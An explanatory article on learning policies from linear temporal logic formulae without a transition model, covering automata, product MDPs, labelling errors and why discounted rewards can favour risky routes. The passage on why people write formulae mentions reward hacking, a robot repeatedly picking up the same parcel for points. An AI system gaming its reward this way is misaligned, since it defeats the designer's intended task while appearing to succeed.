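# Model-free reinforcement learning from temporal logic formulae, and the safety cost of learning by trial and error

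## What a temporal logic objective is, and what learning without a model means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by acting and observing what follows. The designer normally sets the task through a numerical reward, but can also set it with a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that computer scientists first used to state how a correct program must behave over time. An LTL formula can express a task such as "collect the parcel, then deliver it, and never enter the stairwell". Since 2014, researchers have studied agents that learn by trial and error to make such a formula true.

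### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a dock, fetches a parcel from a shelf and carries it to a delivery bay. Two routes lead from the dock to the shelf. The short route takes 1 step but passes an open stairwell, which the robot falls into with probability h = 0.1. The long route takes 4 steps and is safe. The trip from the shelf to the bay takes 1 more step and is also safe.

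The usual mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here the dock, three stretches of corridor on the long route, the shelf, the bay and the stairwell), a set of actions available in each state, and a fixed probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the robot's earlier movements do not affect its chance of falling. Taking the short route from the dock leads to the shelf with probability 0.9 and to the stairwell with probability 0.1, while every other action in the example has only one possible outcome. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and it may be deterministic or partly random.

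In ordinary reinforcement learning each step also yields a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps late counts for 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Discounting keeps the total finite when a run never ends, and it favours early rewards over late ones. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a classical theorem about this set-up: in a finite MDP the agent loses nothing by using a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. The theorem assumes that the reward, too, depends only on the current state and action, and temporal logic tasks often break that assumption.

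### Learning with and without a model

A designer who knew every transition probability would not need learning. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, would compute the best policy directly. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) point out in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that this is seldom possible for robots, because a robot's surroundings and its own mechanics can make the same command move it to different places on different occasions.

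One response is model-based learning, which estimates the probabilities from experience and then plans with the estimates. A robot that had fallen on 6 of 50 attempts at the short route would estimate h as 0.12. Model-free learning finds the value of actions, or the policy itself, directly from experience, without estimating the probabilities.

Q-learning is the best-known model-free method. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number is its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes a in s and then acts as well as it can. After each move from s to a new state s′, the agent corrects a single entry:

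Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate μ sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing the parcel to the bay, μ = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and the entry for the step from shelf to bay already has its correct value of 1. The entry for the short route starts at 0. A safe crossing raises it to 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. If the next attempt ends in the stairwell, from which no reward can follow, the entry drops to about 0.089. Over many attempts, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, it settles at 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which reflects the danger of the stairwell even though the robot never computed h.

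Policy gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy, a function, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability. The agent acts for a while, compares the total reward that followed each action with the total it expected, and adjusts the parameters to make actions that did better than expected more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for robots with continuous movements, discourages large changes to these probabilities on any one batch of experience, because a large change based on noisy data can ruin a working policy.

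Model-free methods spare the agent from building and storing a model, and in 2018 experiments by Hasanbeig and colleagues, their method needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches. The same group acknowledges in its 2019 paper that model-based methods have convenient theoretical guarantees. "Model-free" means only that the agent learns without the transition probabilities. It must still observe its state and, for a temporal logic task, know which facts in the formula are true at each step.

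### The language of the formulae

Atomic propositions are yes-or-no statements about the current state. The delivery robot example uses three: w (the robot is in the stairwell), p (it is at the shelf) and b (it is at the bay). A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. The shelf has the label {p}, and the dock has the empty label because none of the three is true there. As the robot moves, the labels of the states it visits form a sequence called a trace. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace.

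The language adds a few operators for time to "not", "and" and "or". Here φ and ψ stand for any formulae, and the first step is step 0.

| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | φ and ψ are both true at step i |
| φ ∨ ψ | or | at least one of them is true at step i |
| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
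| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Until" is stronger than the English word because φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually, so a robot that waits at the dock forever does not satisfy ¬w U b. The formula φ U ψ is also satisfied immediately if ψ already holds. Vardi (2008) notes in *From Church and Prior to PSL* that this differs from an earlier logic, whose "until" referred strictly to the future. "Eventually", written F φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

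The operators become useful when they are nested. One of Vardi's examples is G(request → F grant), where the arrow means "if … then". It says that a grant eventually follows every request. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, because at every point p will be true again later. FG p means that from some point on, p is always true.

The robot's delivery task is

¬w U (p ∧ (¬w U b)).

Read from the outside in, the robot must stay out of the stairwell until it is at the shelf, and from there stay out of the stairwell until it is at the bay. A patrol between the same two places is a task without an end:

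GF p ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬w.

The robot must visit the shelf infinitely often, visit the bay infinitely often, and never enter the stairwell.

### Satisfaction probability

Because actions can have random outcomes, the same policy can produce different runs, and only some of them may satisfy the formula. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula.

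The long route satisfies the delivery formula with probability 1. The robot is at the dock at step 0, in the corridor at steps 1 to 3, at the shelf at step 4 and at the bay at step 5, and no other run is possible. At step 4, p is true and w has been false throughout. The inner condition ¬w U b also holds from step 4, because b becomes true at step 5 with no fall in between. The short route satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, which is the probability that the robot reaches the shelf at step 1 and the bay at step 2. With probability 0.1, the robot is in the stairwell at step 1, before reaching the shelf. That run violates the formula even if somebody lifts the robot out and it completes the delivery later.

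Under the patrol formula, the short route's probability of success depends on how the robot gets back. If it can travel safely between shelf and bay after passing the stairwell once, it still succeeds with probability 0.9. If it must pass the stairwell on every lap, it survives n laps with probability 0.9ⁿ. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the robot has probability 0 of completing the infinitely many laps a patrol requires.

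Authors differ on what it means for a policy to "satisfy" a formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2018) define it as a satisfaction probability above zero, although their algorithm aims for the highest probability attainable. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, look for policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. Both of the robot's routes meet the first definition, but only the long one satisfies the formula with probability 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as maximising the probability of satisfaction, which is the most useful formulation when no policy is certain to succeed. They stress that this differs from collecting reward, since a policy that is sure to make progress every ten steps is better by their measure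 than one that is equally likely to make progress at every step or to make none at all.

### Finite runs, and tasks that need a memory

Real robots run for a finite time, and training runs are shorter still, so the traces they produce are finite. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) showed that LTLf can express less than it seems to. The patrol formula is an example. On a finite trace, GF p requires that at every step, including the last, p is true then or later. Nothing comes after the last step, so the formula reduces to "p is true at the end". GF b likewise reduces to "b is true at the end". The robot cannot finish at both the shelf and the bay, so it cannot satisfy the patrol formula under LTLf. The delivery formula still expresses the intended task, since a successful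 delivery is complete after finitely many steps.

In both versions, the truth of a formula depends on the history of the run. Arriving at the bay completes the delivery only if the robot has already been to the shelf, but the state "at the bay" is the same either way. *Do It for HER* (2026), which uses LTLf to specify rewards, describes the result as a decision process whose reward depends on the entire history of states and actions, to which classical reinforcement learning methods do not directly apply. The standard remedy is to give the agent a small memory, an automaton that tracks progress through the formula.

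### Safety, liveness and constraints

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, reduced the correctness of programs to two notions. Invariance, now called safety, means that something holds throughout the execution. Eventuality, now called liveness, means that one situation is always eventually followed by another. A run that breaks a safety property such as G ¬w does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property such as GF p cannot fail at a definite step, because the missing visit to the shelf may still come.

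Many practical formulae mix the two. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, keep out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once. The delivery formula mixes them more tightly. A robot that falls before delivery violates it at a definite step, while one that stays at the dock for ever also violates it, but at no particular step. The distinction matters for a learning agent because safety failures are the ones that can do damage during training.

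A formula can be the whole objective or a constraint beside a reward. When the delivery formula is the whole objective, the long route is better, and its three extra steps don't count against it. In a constrained MDP, the designer keeps the reward separate and sets a limit that the policy must respect. Hasanbeig and colleagues make this distinction in their 2019 paper and say their own method treats the formula as the whole objective, since the reward encodes it. Suppose the designer rewards speed and asks only that the robot avoid the stairwell with probability at least 0.95. Always taking the short route breaks the limit. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the routes meets it exactly, with 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and is faster on average than always taking the long route. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether a one-in-ten risk on about half the robot's trips is acceptable.

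### Why people write formulae, and where the practice comes from

The case for formulae rests largely on the problems with rewards. Manganaris and colleagues cite reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a robot that earned a point for each parcel picked up might pick up the same parcel repeatedly. They add that rewards are clumsy for describing tasks with several stages, which a formula can state in a line. Natural language is easier to write than either, but Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulae, that it can be ambiguous. "Deliver the parcel and avoid the stairwell" does not specify whether the robot may go near the stairs after the delivery. The delivery formula does, because its ban on w ends when the robot reaches the bay, unlike the permanent ban in the patrol formula.

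A precise formula can still be wrong. Manganaris and colleagues print the conference-room rule of their office robot without brackets, as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C, where □ is another symbol for G. By the usual convention □ applies only to what immediately follows it, so the printed formula means "if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it now". The rule they describe in words is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C). Whether a formula is satisfied also depends on its labels. In *SpecRLBench* the simulator computes them from the true state of the task, but a robot in a warehouse has to judge from its sensors whether it is at the shelf, and a robot with a faulty sensor can be recorded as satisfying the formula even after it has fallen down the stairs.

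The practice comes from program verification, for which Pnueli proposed temporal logic in 1977. He had in mind chiefly programs that are not supposed to halt, such as operating systems, but he also mentioned programs that drive robots. He adapted the operators F and G from the logic of tense, which the philosopher Arthur Prior had founded in the 1950s. Learning was added in 2014, when Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from an LTL formula so that an agent could look for a policy without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand. Their algorithm estimates those probabilities as it runs, so it is model-based in the sense used here, although Hahn and colleagues count it as the first attempt at the model-free problem. In January 2018 Hasanbeig and colleagues announced the first model-free algorithm for LTL. That October Hahn and colleagues claimed the first model-free solution for omega-regular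 objectives, a class that includes everything LTL can express, and gave small examples in which the 2014 rewards favour the wrong policy. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and that year Hasanbeig and colleagues replied that it had taken up their approach with a different automaton and reward. Both groups' methods remain reference points for later work.

### The risk the agent does not know

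The calculations so far have used h = 0.1, but the robot is not given this value. It has the formula, the labels and a table in which the entries for both routes start at 0. The formula does not distinguish a route that passes the stairwell safely from one that does not, and the label w appears only after the robot has fallen.

A few successful crossings reveal little about how dangerous the short route is. A robot makes ten in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and its experience is then the same as on a route with no danger. Even after a fall, the robot must keep taking the route for Q-learning's convergence proof to apply, because the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A model-based learner has much the same problem, since it too has to count falls to estimate h. Unless it has another source of information, an agent that learns in the real building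 has to take the short route to find out how dangerous it is.

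## Turning the formula into an automaton the agent can follow

Many temporal logic tasks require memory because the right move can depend on what the robot has already done. Suppose the shelf and the bay are at opposite ends of a corridor and the robot starts in the middle. A deterministic policy that considers only position always turns the same way there, so the robot never reaches the other end. Choosing a direction at random in the middle would eventually get the parcel delivered, but only after some unnecessary trips. The robot needs a record of whether it has already been to the shelf. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) point out for a similar grid-world task, in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, that an image of the environment does not contain this record either.

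An automaton supplies the record through a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and label. Software can construct the automaton from the formula before the robot acts.

### The delivery automaton

The automaton for the formula ¬w U (p ∧ (¬w U b)) needs four states. No two of w, p and b are true together in the robot's building, so only four labels can occur. Each column below gives the next state for one label.

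| Current state | Empty label | {p}, shelf | {b}, bay | {w}, stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no parcel | no parcel | parcel | no parcel | failed |
| parcel | parcel | parcel | delivered | failed |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The automaton starts in "no parcel" and reads one label per step, beginning with the dock's. On the long route, the trace is four empty labels, then {p}, then {b}. The automaton stays in "no parcel" for the empty labels, then moves to "parcel" at the shelf and "delivered" at the bay. If the robot takes the short route and falls, the trace begins with an empty label, then {w}, and the automaton is in "failed" from step 1 onwards.

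A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens next. A plain finite automaton with a set of accepting states is enough for any such formula. The delivery formula is co-safe, and its only accepting state is "delivered". Pannacci and colleagues mechanically find the failed states, which are those from which no sequence of labels leads to an accepting state.

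### Tasks without an end

The patrol formula GF p ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬w describes a task that never finishes, so no state can represent success. Its automaton can instead alternate between two goals, p and b.

| Current state | Empty label | {p}, shelf | {b}, bay | {w}, stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shelf next | shelf next | bay next | shelf next | failed |
| bay next | bay next | bay next | shelf next (accepting) | failed |
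| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often (other versions use accepting states instead). The robot triggers the accepting transition once per lap, so the automaton accepts exactly the traces in which the robot completes infinitely many laps without falling.

Both automata so far are deterministic, meaning that each state and label lead to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express all of LTL, and the standard counterexample is FG a, "eventually always a". Suppose one accepted exactly the traces that satisfy FG a. If a stayed true for ever, the trace would satisfy the formula, so the automaton must pass an accepting state after finitely many steps. If a is then false for one step and true again afterwards, the trace can still satisfy the formula,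 so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this for ever produces a trace in which a is false infinitely often, which violates FG a. The automaton still accepts it, because in a deterministic automaton later steps cannot change the states already passed, so the run contains infinitely many accepting states.

A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, can handle FG a. It waits in one state until it guesses that a will hold from then on, then jumps to an accepting state that it can keep only while a stays true. It accepts a trace if at least one way of guessing succeeds. However, unrestricted guessing causes problems for probabilistic model checking, the computation of satisfaction probabilities in a known MDP. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) explains that fully nondeterministic Büchi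 automata can express all of LTL but do not give correct probabilities, while deterministic Büchi automata cannot express all of LTL.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict where nondeterminism can occur. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a version whose states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. Transitions within each part are deterministic, and all accepting states lie in the accepting part, which a run never leaves. The only nondeterministic choices are ε-moves, which jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a label. For FG p ∨ FG b, "park for good at the shelf or park for good at the bay", the initial part is a single waiting state with two ε-moves, one for each parking place. The agent chooses when to jump and where. If it commits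 to the bay while still at the dock, the automaton rejects the run, even if the robot then drives to the bay and stays there. This does no lasting harm, because in the next episode the agent can try a successful policy that moves the robot in the same way but jumps on arrival.

Deterministic Rabin automata avoid guessing by using a more complicated acceptance condition. The condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and the automaton accepts a run if, for some pair (E, F), the run visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often. FG a needs two states, one for "a was false at the last step", which goes in E, and one for "a was true", which goes in F. The model checkers PRISM and Storm use Rabin automata, according to *POPACheck* (2025), which describes a model checker for probabilistic programs. Rabin automata are difficult to use with a learning agent because it is hard to write a reward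 for visiting the states in E only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic ones in their 2018 method to avoid such problems.

### When guessing does no harm

An agent has to make its guesses as it goes, without seeing the future. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much this can lower the probability of acceptance. Let P_sem be the highest probability, over all policies, of producing a trace that the automaton could accept with perfect guesses. Let P_syn be the highest probability of an accepting run when the policy must also make the guesses as it goes. P_syn is never larger than P_sem. An automaton is good for MDPs if the two are equal in every finite MDP.

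Their example of a bad automaton accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but must guess each letter before it arrives. If a fair coin produces the letters, P_sem is 1. The first n guesses are all right with probability 0.5ⁿ, so P_syn is 0. An agent that trusted this automaton would conclude that the task is impossible, although every sequence satisfies it.

Deterministic automata are always good for MDPs because they involve no guessing. Limit-deterministic ones are good for MDPs if their construction meets some side conditions, and Hasanbeig and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that not every published construction does. Some guessing is harmless because a run in a finite MDP settles, with probability 1, into a region that it never leaves. The agent can delay its guess until then, when it has good information. For GF a ∨ GF b, for instance, it can wait to see which letter keeps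 coming up there.

Model checkers can work backwards from the accepting states to find the correct jump, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. Hahn and colleagues therefore recommend automata with few choices and with chances to correct a wrong one, and learning benefited from such automata in their experiments. The usual limit-deterministic construction can offer a number of jumps exponential in the size of the automaton it starts from, and the learner cannot undo a jump. Hahn and colleagues' "slim" automata offer at most two successors at any point and remain good for MDPs.

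### The product of robot and automaton

Each state of the product MDP pairs a state of the building with a state of the automaton. When the robot moves, the building's probabilities determine the new position, and the label of that position determines the new automaton state. From (dock, no parcel), the short route leads to (shelf, parcel) with probability 0.9 and to (stairwell, failed) with probability 0.1. An ε-move becomes an extra action that changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is.

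The building has 7 states and the delivery automaton has 4, so there are 28 pairs. If the robot stays put after a fall or a delivery, only 7 of them can occur. For instance, the pair (bay, no parcel) never occurs because every route to the bay passes the shelf.

In the product, the current pair contains everything about the past that is relevant to the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues state that a policy that looks only at the current pair can therefore reach the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve. In the building itself, this policy has a finite memory, which stores the automaton state.

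The probability depends on where the robot can stay forever. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, define an end component as a set of state-action pairs that is closed, meaning that no possible outcome of its actions leads outside, and strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any of its states to any other without leaving it. A maximal end component is one that no larger end component contains. In a product MDP, an end component is accepted if it contains an accepting transition.

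Hahn and colleagues use a known theorem about end components. Inside an end component, the agent can stay for ever and, with probability 1, take every action in the component infinitely often. If the component is accepting, the agent can therefore trigger an accepting transition infinitely often. Conversely, a run that triggers accepting transitions infinitely often has, with probability 1, settled in an accepting end component. So the highest probability of satisfying the automaton's acceptance condition equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. If the automaton is good for MDPs, this is also the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

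In the patrol example, if the robot can travel safely between shelf and bay, the pairs (shelf, bay next) and (bay, shelf next), with the moves between them, form an accepting end component. The long route reaches it with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.9. If instead every way back to the shelf passes the stairwell, one outcome of that move is (stairwell, failed), from which the robot cannot return. The set is then not closed, so there is no accepting end component and the highest satisfaction probability is 0. The limit of 0.9ⁿ gave the same answer earlier, but the theorem requires neither the limit nor the value 0.9, because whether a region is an end component depends only on which transitions are possible. The probabilities affect the chance of reaching it.

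### Following the automaton without a model

A model-free agent knows neither the probabilities nor which transitions are possible, so it cannot work out the accepting end components in advance. Nor does it have to build the product. As Hasanbeig and colleagues explain, it needs to store only the current automaton state and to observe a label at each step. In Q-learning, one step runs as follows:

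1. The agent looks up the entries for its current pair (s, q) and picks an action a.
2. The robot moves, and the agent observes its new position s′.
3. The labelling function gives the label of s′, and the automaton's table gives the next automaton state q′.
4. The agent corrects the entry Q((s, q), a), using the reward and the entries for (s′, q′).

The transition probabilities affect the agent only through the positions the robot reaches. The agent has the automaton's full table, but it uses the labelling function only at positions it visits. The reward in the last step has to steer the agent towards an accepting end component that it cannot recognise as one, and choosing such a reward is a separate problem. Chang and Bansal directly estimate the probability of reaching a target, using a form of Q-learning without a discount factor. Their proof covers only MDPs where the agent cannot stay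 forever outside the terminal states. They note that collapsing each maximal end component to a single state puts any MDP in this form, but an agent that has not yet discovered the possible transitions does not know which states to collapse.

Pairing positions with automaton states also splits up the agent's experience. Suppose the robot patrols a corridor with an open stairwell. The entries for the corridor under "shelf next" are separate from those under "bay next", so after learning from falls on the way to the shelf, the robot has to learn the same thing again by falling on the way to the bay. A designer can avoid this by using each observed movement to update the entries for every automaton state, which is possible because the automaton's response to any label is known.

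### Formula progression and reward machines

Formula progression keeps the same record without an automaton. After each step, the agent rewrites the formula into what remains to be done. An atomic proposition becomes "true" if the current label contains it and "false" if not. The rule for "until" is

prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)),

which means that either ψ is met now, or φ is met now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. An empty label leaves the delivery formula as it was. At the shelf the rule produces (¬w U b) ∨ (¬w U (p ∧ (¬w U b))). Any trace that satisfies the right-hand side of this "or" also satisfies the left, so the formula simplifies to ¬w U b. At the bay that becomes "true", and in the stairwell it becomes "false". The four formulae that can arise correspond to the four automaton states.

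With progression, the designer does not have to translate the whole formula in advance. What remains after each step is still a formula, which a neural network can take as input when one policy has to serve many tasks. Progression depends on good simplification, because otherwise the formula grows at every step. It also helps little with endless tasks. The patrol formula progresses to itself everywhere except the stairwell, including at the shelf and the bay, so the robot cannot tell from it which end to visit next. Pannacci and colleagues use progression only for co-safe formulae.

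A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward on each transition. The delivery automaton becomes one if the step from "parcel" to "delivered" gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The designer may also write the machine directly, without a formula, and include a reward for reaching the shelf. This gives the designer more freedom but leaves no separate statement of the task to check the rewards against.

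Reward machines also need labels. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the user has to write a labelling function for every environment and task. Their machines instead test the observation directly, using symbolic conditions on the transitions, and Krug and Neider report the same results as with existing reward machines. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, had earlier used conditions that compare a variable with a constant, such as x ≤ 3, for tasks that end. These conditions also provide a distance, since a robot at x = 5 is 2 units from meeting x ≤ 3. Such conditions are easy to write for coordinates but not for the pixels of a camera image.

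### Errors in the formula

A correct translation preserves any mistakes in the formula. For example, the delivery automaton has a state called "parcel", but p means only that the robot is at the shelf. A robot that drives past the shelf, picks nothing up and goes on to the bay therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1. The formula needs a proposition for "the parcel is in the gripper", and the robot needs a sensor to detect this.

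The formula also doesn't cover the trip home, because its ban on the stairwell ends when the agent reaches the bay. Pannacci and colleagues note that no co-safe formula can require an agent to avoid something for ever, and in their own avoidance tasks the ban ends when the task does.

Other formulae are too easy to satisfy. As a delivery rule, G(p → F b) requires a visit to the bay after every visit to the shelf, but a robot that never leaves the dock also satisfies it, because it never visits the shelf. The product has an accepting end component at the dock, so a learner that maximises satisfaction probability gains nothing by moving. Adding F p removes this loophole. A designer can check for such cases before training by running the automaton on the trace of a robot that does nothing.

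### Automata that grow too large

The formula for "visit n places in any order", F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, grows by one short term per place, but a deterministic automaton for it needs 2ⁿ states because it must track which places the robot has visited. Ten places need 1,024 states. In a building with 1,000 positions, the product then has about a million pairs of position and automaton state, each with its own entries in the agent's table.

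In the worst case, the automaton is far larger. Translating an LTL formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can already cause exponential growth, as *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) explains, though the translation is usually efficient in practice. Making the result deterministic can add a second exponential increase. Hahn and colleagues prove that building any Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so choosing another type of automaton does not remove the problem. For limit-deterministic automata, Hasanbeig and colleagues cite a construction that gives an automaton of only exponential size for formulae with no "until" inside an "always", and of nearly the size of a Rabin automaton for the rest. Most robot tasks in this literature have simple formulae, which usually give small automata. Translation time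 can still be a problem when there are many formulae. Pannacci and colleagues found translation too slow to do during training, so they prepared the automata for 10,000 formulae beforehand.

### Wrong labels

A labelling error can have lasting effects because the automaton keeps its state. Suppose the robot's shelf detector fires by mistake at 1% of the steps the robot spends elsewhere. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single false alarm moves the automaton to "parcel", and the robot then heads for the bay with an empty gripper and records a delivery. Missing a fall during training also does harm, because the agent learns from that run that the short route is safe.

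One remedy is to keep a probability for each automaton state. If the detector is 80% sure that the robot is at the shelf, the agent assigns 0.8 to "parcel" and 0.2 to "no parcel" and updates both with the next label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies this approach to reward machines. It distinguishes the perfect labelling function from the agent's noisy one and defines rewards over beliefs about the machine's state.

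### Learning the labels together with the policy

Pannacci and colleagues drop the labelling function. Their agent receives images, a formula, and a reward of 1 when the formula is satisfied, −1 when it is irreparably violated and 0 otherwise. A neural network, the grounder, estimates from the image which proposition is true. The agent progresses the formula with the most likely proposition and passes the progressed formula to its policy, which it trains with PPO.

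The grounder learns from the rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's grounder gives an early image an 80% chance of being the shelf and a later one a 100% chance of being the bay. The automaton uses these estimates to predict a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. If the real reward is 0, training lowers the probability the grounder gives to the shelf in the early image. The automaton must be differentiable for this to work, so that the error in the predicted reward can pass back through it to the network.

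Several labellings can fit the same rewards. If the only task were F p ∧ F b, the grounder could swap shelf and bay and still predict every reward correctly. The delivery formula rules out the swap because it fixes the order. Pannacci and colleagues train on many formulae at once, which provides enough of these constraints that they don't need the intermediate rewards earlier single-task work used.

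They tested the agent in a 7 × 7 grid world and on a continuous plane with coloured zones, and shuffled the layout in every episode. The table gives the average total reward, where 1 means success every time. The earlier method, by Kuo and colleagues (2020), also works without known labels.

| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits in sequence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
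| Grid, sequences of 15 visits (unseen) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, visits while avoiding an item | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance with 5 visits (unseen) | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Plane, visits in sequence | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, visits while avoiding a zone | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

On the grid, the agent performs almost as well when it learns the labels as when it is given the true ones. On the plane, the grounder is more than 95% accurate, but all three methods fail at avoidance, including the one with true labels. The difficulty there is learning the policy. The longer avoidance tasks on the grid are also far from solved. If every run ended in success or violation, an average of 0.767 would mean that nearly 12% ended in violation.

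The experiments are easier than a real warehouse because exactly one proposition is true at a time, every proposition concerns the agent's location, and the images contain no noise. The rewards also come from the true labels, which the simulator has but the agent does not. In a real building, a person or a reliable sensor would still have to judge whether each run had satisfied the formula.

The grounder also learned faster on the avoidance tasks, which Pannacci and colleagues attribute to the negative rewards for violations. In the grid world, the agent learns to recognise lava, the item to avoid, from episodes that end when it steps in, and a delivery robot trained the same way would learn to recognise stairwells partly by falling down them.

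## Choosing a reward that makes the agent satisfy the formula

The simplest reward for the delivery task is 1 when the robot completes the delivery and 0 otherwise. With this reward and γ = 0.95, the robot learns to take the short, dangerous route. That route brings it to the bay at step 2 with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.812. The long route always succeeds, but only at step 5, so its value is 0.95⁵ = 0.774. (Here the robot receives the reward for being at the bay. In the earlier Q-learning example it received the reward for the last move, which removes one factor of γ from both values but doesn't change their order.) Q-learning correctly finds the policy with the largest discounted reward, but that policy is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

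The long route has the higher value if γ⁵ > (1 − h)γ², which simplifies to γ³ > 1 − h. For h = 0.1, γ must exceed the cube root of 0.9, which is about 0.9655. For h = 0.01, it must exceed about 0.9967. The designer has to choose γ before training, when nobody knows h.

A penalty for falling can make the robot prefer the long route, but the size needed depends on h. A penalty of c lowers the value of the short route by h × 0.95c. At γ = 0.95 and h = 0.1, the long route has the higher value once c exceeds 0.41, but at h = 0.01 the penalty must exceed 12.6, because a rarer fall contributes less to the expected reward. A very large penalty can stop the robot from taking either route. Suppose c = 100 and the long route also has a 1% chance of a fall, just before the shelf. Its value is then 0.99 × 0.774 − 0.01 × 0.95⁴ × 100, or about −0.05. Staying at the dock has value 0, so the robot never leaves,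 although the long route would satisfy the formula with probability 0.99.

### Why no discounted reward suits every building

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this difficulty affects every discounted reward. The proof uses the simplest kind of task, reachability, in which the agent only has to reach a target eventually. The designer knows the states, actions and labels, but chooses a reward and a discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. For some sets of states and actions, whatever the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the largest discounted reward does not have the largest chance of reaching the target.

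The proof compares two nearly identical environments. Suppose a robot can reach the next floor by taking a ramp or waiting for a lift. In the first building, the ramp always works and the lift never comes, so a correct reward must give the ramp a higher value than waiting, by some margin. In the second building, the ramp fails with a tiny probability, and the lift arrives with a tiny probability at each step. Waiting is now the better policy because the lift is certain to arrive eventually. But a discounted sum depends mostly on the early steps, when the two buildings almost always behave alike. If the probabilities are small enough, the ramp still has the higher value.

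With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.95, for example, a ramp that works 99% of the time has value 0.94. Waiting for a lift that comes with probability 0.01 at each step has value 0.16, although it succeeds with probability 1. A γ closer to 1 would give the lift the higher value, but with a slow enough lift the ramp would come out ahead again. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run, so adding memory to the reward does not help. Alur and colleagues say that the proof adapts easily to safety formulae.

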